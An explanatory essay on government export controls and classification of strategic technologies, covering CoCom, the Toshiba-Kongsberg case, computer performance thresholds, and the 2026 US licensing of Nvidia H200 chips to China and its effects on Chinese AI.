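# Why governments regulate access to strategic technologies: export controls, classification and restricted capabilities

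## Why do governments restrict access to technology, and what exactly can they restrict?

Governments restrict access to strategic technologies, meaning those they believe affect military power or national security, even if they also have civilian uses. Over the past century they have restricted machine tools, reactor designs, encryption software, the work of foreign scientists and, in 2026, the use of AI models over the internet. They rely mainly on two legal instruments, export controls and classification. An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or information to certain places or people, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Classification is the legal marking of information as secret, so that only people who have clearance and need the information may have it. Other rules govern who may work in a laboratory, who may buy a dangerous material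 and what services a company may sell to foreigners.

### One licence, taken apart

By 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had allowed the chip designer Nvidia to sell 75,000 AI chips to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Export licence decisions are normally confidential, but this one became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records covering six months of applications. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the department had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter.

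A licence is government permission for one transaction or a class of transactions, and it does not show that the goods have shipped. The released U.S. tables of AI chip approvals for China carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, testified in July that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia told reporters that it has since stopped shipping the model in question, the H200, to China.

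Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) uses. BIS issues and applies the US rules for these items, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The H200 is clearly dual-use, since the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks targets. Mast calls such chips "the cutting edge of warfare" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).

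Licensing officers cannot tell from the chip which of these uses a buyer has in mind, so they look at the end user, the person or organisation that will finally use the item, and at the end use, what that user will do with it. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, about 31 per cent. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by AsiaOne, called a share of that size astonishing and questioned whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review. However, a listing is an allegation about a company and does not establish what it would do with these particular chips, and BIS had attached conditions that were supposed to deal with that.

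The conditions date from January 2026. Before then, an application like Nvidia's faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials would refuse it unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, including the H200. To qualify, the exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must name any remote users who are in, or belong to companies from, China, Russia,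 Iran, North Korea and a few other places.

The demand for a list of remote users arises because people can use a chip in a data centre without ever coming near it. Controlling who holds a chip no longer guarantees control over who uses it, so a government has to decide which of the two it wants to control.

### Five things a government can restrict

A physical thing is the easiest to control. An H200 is in one place at a time, a customs officer can open the crate, and officials can ration it by number, as BIS does with its limit of one chip for China for every two at home. Smugglers can get around all this, but they have to move the goods crate by crate. (Some of Nvidia's own applications relied on possible smuggling fronts as go-betweens, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.)

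Recorded information is harder to restrict because its holder can share it and still keep it. This is true of a drawing of a warhead component, source code, and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission. Limiting the number of copies a recipient gets is pointless, since a second copy adds nothing to the first. No government can recall a file that has spread, so controls do little unless they prevent the first leak.

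Governments can also restrict some transfers of know-how. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and personal contact and find hard to write down. An inspector can't seize the skill an engineer has built up over ten years of getting good wafers out of an etching machine, because no document contains it. The skill spreads slowly, when the engineer changes jobs or trains a colleague, and this makes it easier for a government to contain. US law covers some of these transfers as "deemed exports". When someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. A California firm that teaches a controlled process to an Iranian engineer on its own staff may therefore need the same licence as it would to send the instructions to Iran.

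A service lets a customer use a technology without possessing it. A company in Shanghai can train a model by renting time on advanced chips in a data centre abroad, without importing anything. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities from this kind of remote use. The chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). A service provider can usually see which accounts are active and can close them, while a chip seller can no longer monitor or cut off use after delivery.

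Access to a capability is the newest thing that governments control. A capability is what a system enables a given user to do, as distinct from the device, file or document that embodies it. People usually get AI capabilities through hosted access, which means using a model through a website or programming interface while it stays on the provider's computers. Unlike someone who rents only chips, a user with hosted access can have the model do a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, without supplying the model or knowing how to run it. Some users may get more of a capability than others. Providers already adjust this through safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring they use to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Some users get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what the safeguards are meant to block. The clearest case so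 far of a government controlling this access is the export control order that barred foreign nationals from two AI models for 18 days in June 2026, issued by the United States.

A single technology can exist in all five forms. An AI company buys chips, stores weights, employs engineers, and may sell both computing time and hosted access, so a government that wants to restrict AI has at least five things it could restrict. It also has to expect buyers to switch from one form to another. A buyer who cannot import chips will try to rent them, and one who cannot rent them may try to copy someone's weights or use a hosted model.

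### What the restriction is for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its January rule is needed to maintain American "technological superiority". Officials give this motive more often than any other. It is modest in one sense, because a government can stay ahead by delaying its rival's access to a technology rather than denying it for ever. It can allow exports of older products once it has better ones, provided that it keeps moving the threshold. The limit on the number of H200s reflects the same thinking, as BIS officials wanted to ensure that computing capabilities in the destination country would not exceed those of the United States, or its capacity to supply them.

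Governments that try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons want to limit the number of holders, because each new one adds a chance of theft, accident, war or an arms race with neighbours. They therefore have to deny the technology to almost everyone, including friends, and keep denying it indefinitely, even when it is old. A bomb design from 1945 would not give anyone a lead over a modern army, but it would still be very dangerous in the hands of a state that has no bomb.

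Borders matter much less when the concern is misuse by private individuals, because a citizen can release a pathogen as easily as a foreigner can. Governments can better address this risk by screening individuals and what they request. American laboratories that hold anthrax, for example, must register with the government and put staff with access through a security check, wherever those staff were born. An export control alone does little to prevent such misuse, because it applies based on whether a technology crosses a border or on the recipient's nationality, and neither is a good indicator of who intends harm. It can still help when the most likely attackers are abroad and have no other supplier.

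Using technology as a bargaining tool requires nearly the opposite of denying access. A government that hopes to extract concessions from another by threatening to withhold a technology must first let the other government have it, and preferably come to rely on it, while keeping the ability to cut off access. A service suits this purpose better than a machine, because a machine already delivered keeps working for some time after the seller's government decides to withhold the technology, at least until it needs parts.

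Lastly, a state may want a technology for itself. A government that has learned to break a rival's cipher loses the advantage as soon as the rival finds out, so it hides the method's existence. Governments usually protect such technologies through secrecy, and sometimes also claim a right to be served first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its own orders ahead of a supplier's other customers. The January rule has a similar civilian provision, which requires that chip exports not delay deliveries to American buyers.

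Most controls mix these motives, which causes trouble when the motives conflict. The H200 policy sets performance ceilings to protect the US lead, screens customers to limit who else might use the chips, and favours domestic buyers. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the sales could go ahead in exchange for a 25 per cent fee for the US government. The fee serves none of the security motives, but it gives the government a financial interest in approving licences, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an approval reflects a judgment about risk.

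### Denial and leverage

Much of this theory rests on a distinction that Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, drew in *Arms and Influence* (1966) between brute force and coercion. A state that uses brute force takes or denies something directly, without the target's cooperation, whereas coercion works only if the target decides to comply. The target must therefore have something to lose and believe that it will lose it by defying the state and keep it by complying. A permanent embargo fails as a means of coercion because the buyer has already lost the goods and gains nothing by complying.

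According to Mastanduno (1985), in *Strategies of Economic Containment*, scholars broadly agree that attempts to use economic instruments for political objectives are likely to fail. They base this view on cases such as the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy in 1935–36 and American sanctions against Castro's Cuba, which were largely meant to make a government change its conduct. The governments in CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc, mainly wanted to hold down Soviet military capability, whatever Soviet leaders decided. Italy's defiance of the League is therefore poor evidence of whether CoCom's restrictions achieved that aim.

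Mastanduno distinguishes two kinds of denial. A strategic embargo targets military capability, while economic warfare targets the whole economy behind it. His example is the integrated circuit. In 1982 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could make enough basic circuits for its armed forces, but not enough for its economy. A strategic embargo would allow Western firms to sell those circuits, because the Soviet armed forces had priority for domestic production and were already getting all they needed. Economic warfare would block the sale because the circuits would help modernise Soviet industry. Even a strategic embargo would block the sale of the technology for making the circuits if Soviet engineers could use it to build more sophisticated ones than they could already make.

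The same test can sharpen the argument about the H200. If the Chinese armed forces already get all the computing they want from Chinese chips, imports mainly help the civilian economy, and only someone who favours economic warfare should object. If the military is also short of computing, imports ease that shortage and a strategic embargo would cover them. Mast assumes there is a military shortage when he speaks of the cutting edge of warfare, and anyone who calls the chips ordinary commercial goods assumes there is none, but neither description establishes which is true.

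The narrow policy tends to widen in practice. Førland's *The History of Economic Warfare* (1993) describes how lists of prohibited goods grew until, by the Second World War, they covered everything, on the reasoning that any good can matter to a modern war effort. The link between wealth and power encourages this widening. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, a review by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that economics and technology are crucial components of national security and that a strong economy can produce breakthroughs that feed further growth. Førland notes that economists have proposed a different test, under which the most strategic item is the one that is relatively most expensive for the adversary to make at home, whatever its military use. A civilian machine tool that a rival could copy only at ruinous cost would then rank above a rifle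 it already makes cheaply.

The theory of leverage goes back to Albert Hirschman, whose 1945 book on trade and national power grew out of the years between the wars. Hirschman studied asymmetrical interdependence, a relationship in which both sides gain from trade but one could do without it far more easily. Germany in the 1930s gained leverage over weaker states in Eastern Europe by expanding its trade with them, which made them politically dependent. In *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship*, Mastanduno (1998) calls this a classic case.

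Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). They argue that payments, data and supply chains tend to run through a few hubs because every user gains by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), provided that it has domestic institutions able to do this and the hub is hard to avoid. The two effects compete to some extent, because a state that cuts a user off from a hub can no longer watch what that user does there.

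Supporters of the American controls on China see them as a prime example of this power. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno are sceptical, particularly about the long run. They argue from the history of CoCom that control regimes expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. The Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway, they note, and the present regime is similarly porous. In *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare* (2025), they expect a long, grinding campaign, with blowback and allies who may be less and less willing to help. These objections seem to weaken the case for using controls as leverage more than the case for using them to delay a rival, since a leaky embargo may still slow a rival down, while a threat to close a hub loses force as customers find alternatives.

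Governments have also tried to weaken a rival and influence its behaviour at the same time. In Mastanduno's account, the United States exploited Japan's dependence on imported raw materials in the late 1930s to weaken its capacity for war and to influence its behaviour in South-East Asia. The two aims work against each other, because a government that expects to lose its supplies whatever it does has reason to act while its stocks last. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, about four months after Washington cut off its oil, though the attack also had other causes. *Economic Warfare* (Harrison, 2023), a study of the two world wars, concludes more generally that the threat of economic warfare is powerful, "although not always as hoped".

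### An illustrative sum

A small calculation shows how much a control aimed at delay has to achieve before it is worth having. The numbers are invented and the unit is arbitrary. Let

net value = (chance the control holds × years of delay × yearly value of the lead) − (yearly cost × years in force) − loss from the rival's own substitutes.

The yearly cost covers lost sales, paperwork and enforcement. The final term represents the harm done when a rival cut off by foreign suppliers builds its own industry. That industry then takes customers from those suppliers and reduces the bargaining power of the government that imposed the controls.

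Suppose a control has a 0.6 chance of holding, it delays the rival by three years if it holds, and each year of lead is worth 10. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 3 × 10 = 18. If the control costs 2 a year for five years and the rival's substitutes cost 4, the net benefit is 18 − 10 − 4 = +4, so the control is worth having.

Foreign availability is the extent to which a restricted buyer can get something equivalent elsewhere. If the rival finds another supplier and the delay falls from three years to one, the benefit falls to 6 while the costs stay the same, giving a net result of 6 − 10 − 4 = −8. With these figures, the control breaks even at a delay of two years and four months. Leaving the control in place too long can also eliminate its net benefit. Even with the full three years of delay, the net benefit is zero if the control stays in force for seven years instead of five. This is a realistic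 risk because adding items to control lists is much easier than removing them.

The sum also helps show which term people disagree about. Kessler defended the H200 decision in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This can be read as a claim about the last term, that if American firms refuse to sell, Chinese firms will build substitutes sooner and the loss will be large. Mast's case depends on the yearly value of the lead, which he thinks is very high because the chips are useful in warfare. Both could be right. Evidence that Chinese chipmakers are improving is relevant to Kessler's claim but not to Mast's.

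The formula leaves out a good deal. It treats its terms as independent, but a longer expected delay gives a rival more reason to invest in substitutes, and an item that is very costly to copy is also the one most worth learning to copy. It also ignores timing. Harrison concludes from the world wars that modern economies are resilient and that economic warfare acts slowly, though powerfully in the end, but the controlling country's own exporters lose sales from the first day. The formula also omits friction with allies and the effect of one embargo on the next. The economist Alasdair Smith, writing about trade with the Soviet bloc, suggested that the United States may have ended up with the worst of all worlds, a reputation for imposing embargoes that do not work. Smith also modelled how expectations shape multinational companies' investments and therefore their exposure to an embargo, since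 a firm that expects a cut-off can arrange its business to reduce the harm.

The formula is also designed for only one of the motives. It leaves out the value of keeping access open so that a government can threaten to close it, and of what officials learn by seeing who applies for licences. It could be badly misleading if applied to the spread of nuclear weapons or to an engineered pathogen, because a 0.4 chance of failure might outweigh everything else in those cases, and multiplying it into an average hides that. Even when a control is meant only to delay a rival, nobody can directly observe the most important number, the years of delay, because it depends on when the rival would have had the technology without the control.

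## How do export controls on goods work, and do they buy time?

The United States and its allies have restricted trade in physical goods since 1949, and these restrictions provide the longest record of how much controls delay a rival. They have covered machine tools, computers, satellites and, since 2022, AI chips. How well a control works depends a good deal on how officials write and enforce it, so this section starts with the procedure.

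### From the control list to the penalty

Suppose a data centre company in Malaysia orders a batch of Nvidia's H200 AI chips. The exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which describes goods mainly by the level of technical performance above which they need a licence. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip of 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The threshold is 4,800, just below the A100's TPP and far below the H200's, which is about 15,800.

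Next the exporter looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 holds those under a US arms embargo, including China. Malaysia is outside that group, but in its November 2026 rule on remote use, BIS also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

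The exporter must also consider the buyer. Goods below every threshold can still need a licence if the exporter knows they are going to a weapons programme, or to a firm on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations it considers a risk.

After delivery, the Malaysian company still needs American permission to re-export its chips to a firm in China. US law also covers some goods that have never been in the United States. A foreign product generally counts as American if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. For some goods, including chips for certain data centres under the November rule, there is no minimum share. The "foreign direct product rule" covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or tools. Under this rule, the US government can forbid a Taiwanese factory to make advanced chips for a Chinese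 customer.

A wilful violation of ECRA can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction and bar a company from receiving American exports. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

Before officials can punish anyone, they have to find out where the goods went, and that often requires the help of the buyer's government. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that China allowed no checks on delivered American computers until 1998, and that the backlog of inspections was about 700 in January 2002. In one case, Russia obtained 16 IBM computers after the United States had refused several licences, and installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb.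 The United States demanded them back, and after two years of negotiation Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that a bill before Congress would instead require advanced chips to carry a means of tracking their location.

### CoCom and its vetoes

An export control by one country achieves little if its allies sell the same goods. In November 1949 the United States and several Western European governments therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It eventually included Japan and every NATO member except Iceland. It had no treaty and probably no written agreement, and its delegates met secretly in Paris. Much of what outsiders learned about how it worked comes from *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, by the Office of Technology Assessment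 (1979), a research office of the US Congress.

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and nearly all the arguments concerned the industrial list, which had three grades. Members could not sell goods in the top grade without CoCom's permission, could sell those in the middle grade up to a quota, and could sell the rest as long as they monitored and reported the end use. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and then settled at around 150. This complicates Lind and Mastanduno's argument that control regimes expand over time, since CoCom's embargo shrank when tension eased and the Europeans pushed for more trade. Item counts are a crude measure, though, because one broad entry can cover more goods than ten narrow ones.

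To sell an embargoed item, a firm asked its government to request an exception, and every member had to agree. They nearly always did, rejecting 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, yet it also made close to half of all requests, mostly because its firms led the world in computers.

America's allies resented both the vetoes and the delays. CoCom was supposed to decide within 18 days, and the United States missed that deadline more than any other member. French and German firms that used American parts also needed American re-export licences, and some suspected Washington of delaying the licences to help their competitors. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision nine months later, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

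Washington had once been able to insist on controls because its aid to Western Europe was worth more than Western Europe's trade with the East. In 1949 the aid came to $6.3 billion and the trade to $1.8 billion, but by 1955 the trade was worth more. After that, CoCom depended on its members' belief in it. The French and German officials interviewed by the Office of Technology Assessment did think it useful, at least for goods of clear military value. They also thought commercial rivalry helped limit exports, because companies have their own reasons not to sell their best technology to future competitors.

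### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known failure involved eight milling machines. Around 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, wanted machines that could cut large ship propellers very smoothly. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* explains that smoother propellers make less noise, which makes submarines harder to track. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, made such machines, but CoCom's rules forbade the sale. Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to the company inquiry described in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

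The company altered four large machines to look less capable and called them "vertical boring and drilling machines" in the export papers. Japan's trade ministry allowed the export. The machines reached a Leningrad factory in 1983, and staff of Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker that supplied the computer controls, restored their full capability. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the contract was worth $17 million and that a second one, for four smaller machines shipped in 1984, was worth $10.7 million.

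The governments involved took years to admit what had happened. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by an unnamed CIA officer who worked on the case, gives a chronology. The United States first took its intelligence to Tokyo in 1986, and Japan denied the violation. The United States returned in December with better evidence, but Japan rejected that too, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway opened a serious investigation early in 1987, but Japan admitted the violation only between May and July, after the story had reached the American press and Congress. By then it was too late to prosecute the sale of the machines, because a three-year time limit had expired. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in March 1988 for the parts and software they had sent after the machines, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported. Congress added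 sanctions that August, over the administration's objections. Japan and Norway tightened their export laws.

American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter and so compromised Western security. Toshiba replied that the Soviets already had comparable French equipment. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, and that many had gone to military plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The timing also casts doubt on the American claim, because Western navies were already tracking a quieter class of Soviet submarine, the Victor III, at the end of the 1970s, several years before Toshiba's machines arrived. John Walker, a US Navy communications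 specialist who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s, is often credited with alerting the Soviets to how easily the Americans could hear their submarines.

The machines may well have helped Soviet yards make good propellers faster and more consistently, but they can't have started the quietening. The CIA officer also gives a reason to be cautious about the official damage estimates: many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more submarine spending.

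### The weaker successor

CoCom closed in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to control exports against. Two years later, 33 countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on common control lists and tell one another about certain sales and refusals. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and no other member can overturn them. One member may "undercut" another by selling what the other has just refused to sell. McLoughlin and Fergusson also note that the arrangement has no named target.

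Members still have to reach consensus to change the lists, which gives Russia a say over what goes on them. This is one reason the United States has bypassed Wassenaar when it wanted controls on China. It bargained directly with the Netherlands and Japan, the two other countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, to stop sales of that equipment. It has also ignored the arrangement when loosening controls. In 2002 it raised its own limit on computer exports without waiting for the other members to agree.

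### How a threshold ages

The export limit on computers is an example of a fixed threshold in a fast-moving industry. Officials measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and from 1996 they sorted buyers' countries into four tiers. The table, which draws on McLoughlin and Fergusson, gives the level above which an exporter needed a licence. From 1996 the figures are for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

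| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (all destinations) |
| 1994 | 1,500 (all destinations) |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit grew 974-fold in ten years, almost exactly doubling every year. It had to rise quickly to cover only unusual machines. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer performed at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. Engineers had also learned to link cheap machines into clusters, so a buyer could assemble substantial computing power from parts that needed no licence. But older computers didn't lose their military usefulness as quickly as the limit rose. A Cray supercomputer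 of 958 MTOPS had been enough to design the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter.

The threshold therefore reflected what the government thought it could still control, and by 2002 this had little to do with what was dangerous. Licensing had already declined as a result. *Export Controls*, a 1998 audit by the General Accounting Office, found that the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

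Officials justified each increase by citing foreign availability, and in 2002 the auditors tested that claim. The president had reported to Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, capable of about 190,000 MTOPS, would soon be widely available, and had listed ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the auditors contacted all ten and found only one, the American company Unisys, making such a machine. Several of the others had no plans to make one because there was little software or demand for it. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability, on the grounds that industry had already made its case informally.

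The State Department answered that the details hardly mattered, because countries could get the same power by clustering smaller computers. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. The government raised the limit based on a forecast from the industry that wanted it raised, while two of its own departments disagreed about the main technical point.

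In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop and set the new limit at 0.75. The limit had risen to 70 by April 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024).

### What controls cost the exporter

The most thorough Cold War estimate of the costs comes from *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study by a panel of the US National Academies. It put the direct cost of national security controls to the American economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion, roughly 0.2 per cent of national output, along with about 188,000 jobs. Most of the loss came from sales to other Western countries, where customers disliked the delays and re-export rules and bought elsewhere. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a 1984 press report, also describes customers doing this. The panel's estimate relies heavily on a survey of companies,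 which had reason to overstate their losses. It also leaves out whatever the controls saved in defence spending, which is much harder to estimate.

Satellites are a clearer test because the rules changed on a known date. In 1998 Congress investigated allegations that two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. In March 1999 commercial satellites came under the State Department's munitions rules, so even a bolt for a communications satellite could need the same kind of licence as a missile part.

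A 2007 US government survey of the space industry estimated that companies lost nearly $600 million a year in foreign sales because of these rules between 2003 and 2006. European firms began to advertise satellites with no American parts, which Chinese rockets could launch without US approval. American manufacturers' share of world satellite revenue fell from about 60 per cent in the late 1990s to about 40 per cent by the mid-2000s. The telecommunications crash of 2000 also hurt these companies, however, so the rules probably explain only part of the fall. Meanwhile, China learned to build communications satellites for export and launched one for Nigeria in 2007. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules.

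### The AI chip thresholds since 2022

Under the controls of 7 October 2022, an AI chip needed a licence for China if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the computing power of its best chips, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by dropping the connection test. It also added a test for performance density, which relates computing power to the area of the chip, so that firms could not avoid the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones.

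Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under another limit of 2,400. It kept fast memory, which is very important for running a trained model. In April 2025 BIS stopped sales of the H20 with an "is-informed letter", which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking. Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on unsold stock. The government agreed that summer to license the chip.

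The threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP) was still in place in late 2026, but the case-by-case review introduced in January covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, which Washington had blocked the year before. The November rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced.

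The computer limits of the 1990s rose because ordinary machines overtook them, but the US government chose to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 while Chinese suppliers were still well short of offering an equivalent. According to David Feith, a former US official who favours strict controls, Huawei's newest chip in 2026 still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

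Export controls have most clearly affected China's ability to make chips. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller considers what would have happened without them. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks that SMIC, with state funding, would by now have been second only to TSMC, Taiwan's industry leader. His estimate is speculative and rather generous, since Samsung and Intel both have the machines and have struggled to keep up with TSMC. There is firmer evidence that China is short of AI chips. American officials expected Huawei to make only 200,000 in 2025, whereas China had legally imported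 about a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before.

More recent estimates support this. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the American research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's output of AI computing power in 2026 at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. That share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. By that measure, the 879,000 chips that Commerce has approved would be a substantial addition, if they were ever delivered.

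The effect on AI models looks much smaller. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months (ranging from four to 14) on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. That lag is surprisingly short if the gap in computing power is anywhere near 20 to one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes this to efficiency and argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the hardware shortage. The usual example is DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models matched much more expensive American ones in early 2025.

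However, DeepSeek trained those models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to pass the 2022 test, so its success is better evidence of a badly drawn threshold than of what a tight one would do. Chinese firms have also obtained smuggled chips. Epoch AI finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth reaching China through Malaysia, and Miller reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over two million chips from TSMC before 2024. The figures for computing power made in a single year also exclude the hardware that Chinese laboratories had already bought.

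DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The shortage may matter most after training. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service when R1 became popular, presumably because it could not run the model for everyone who wanted it. But Miller cites press reports that up to 80 per cent of the AI chips in Chinese data centres may be idle, which suggests that poor management also contributes to the shortage.

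People who think the controls have built up China's chip industry point first to its spending. China's investment in chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent in early 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. Eye on China's newsletter article *Where Are They Now* reports that China supplied 41 per cent of its own AI chips in 2025, up from under 10 per cent in 2020. That figure is a share of the Chinese market, from which the controls have removed the best foreign products, so it is consistent with Huawei making only a small fraction of what Nvidia makes. Beijing had also been subsidising chipmakers heavily since 2014, years before the main controls, so the controls cannot have caused the whole effort. They probably made it more urgent, and they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

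The controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied language-model projects around the dates of major American policy announcements. The weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. The comparison with American projects helps to rule out a worldwide surge of interest as the cause, but it can't rule out other developments in China at the same time, such as popular model releases or the government's campaign for open-source software.

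American chipmakers have so far suffered less from export controls than satellite makers did. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. Booming demand for AI chips elsewhere has made losing the Chinese market less damaging.

On this evidence, the controls on chipmaking tools have bought the most time, probably several years, because ASML has no competitor and its machines are extremely hard to copy. The controls on finished chips have made computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but nobody has shown how much of the seven-month gap between models they caused.

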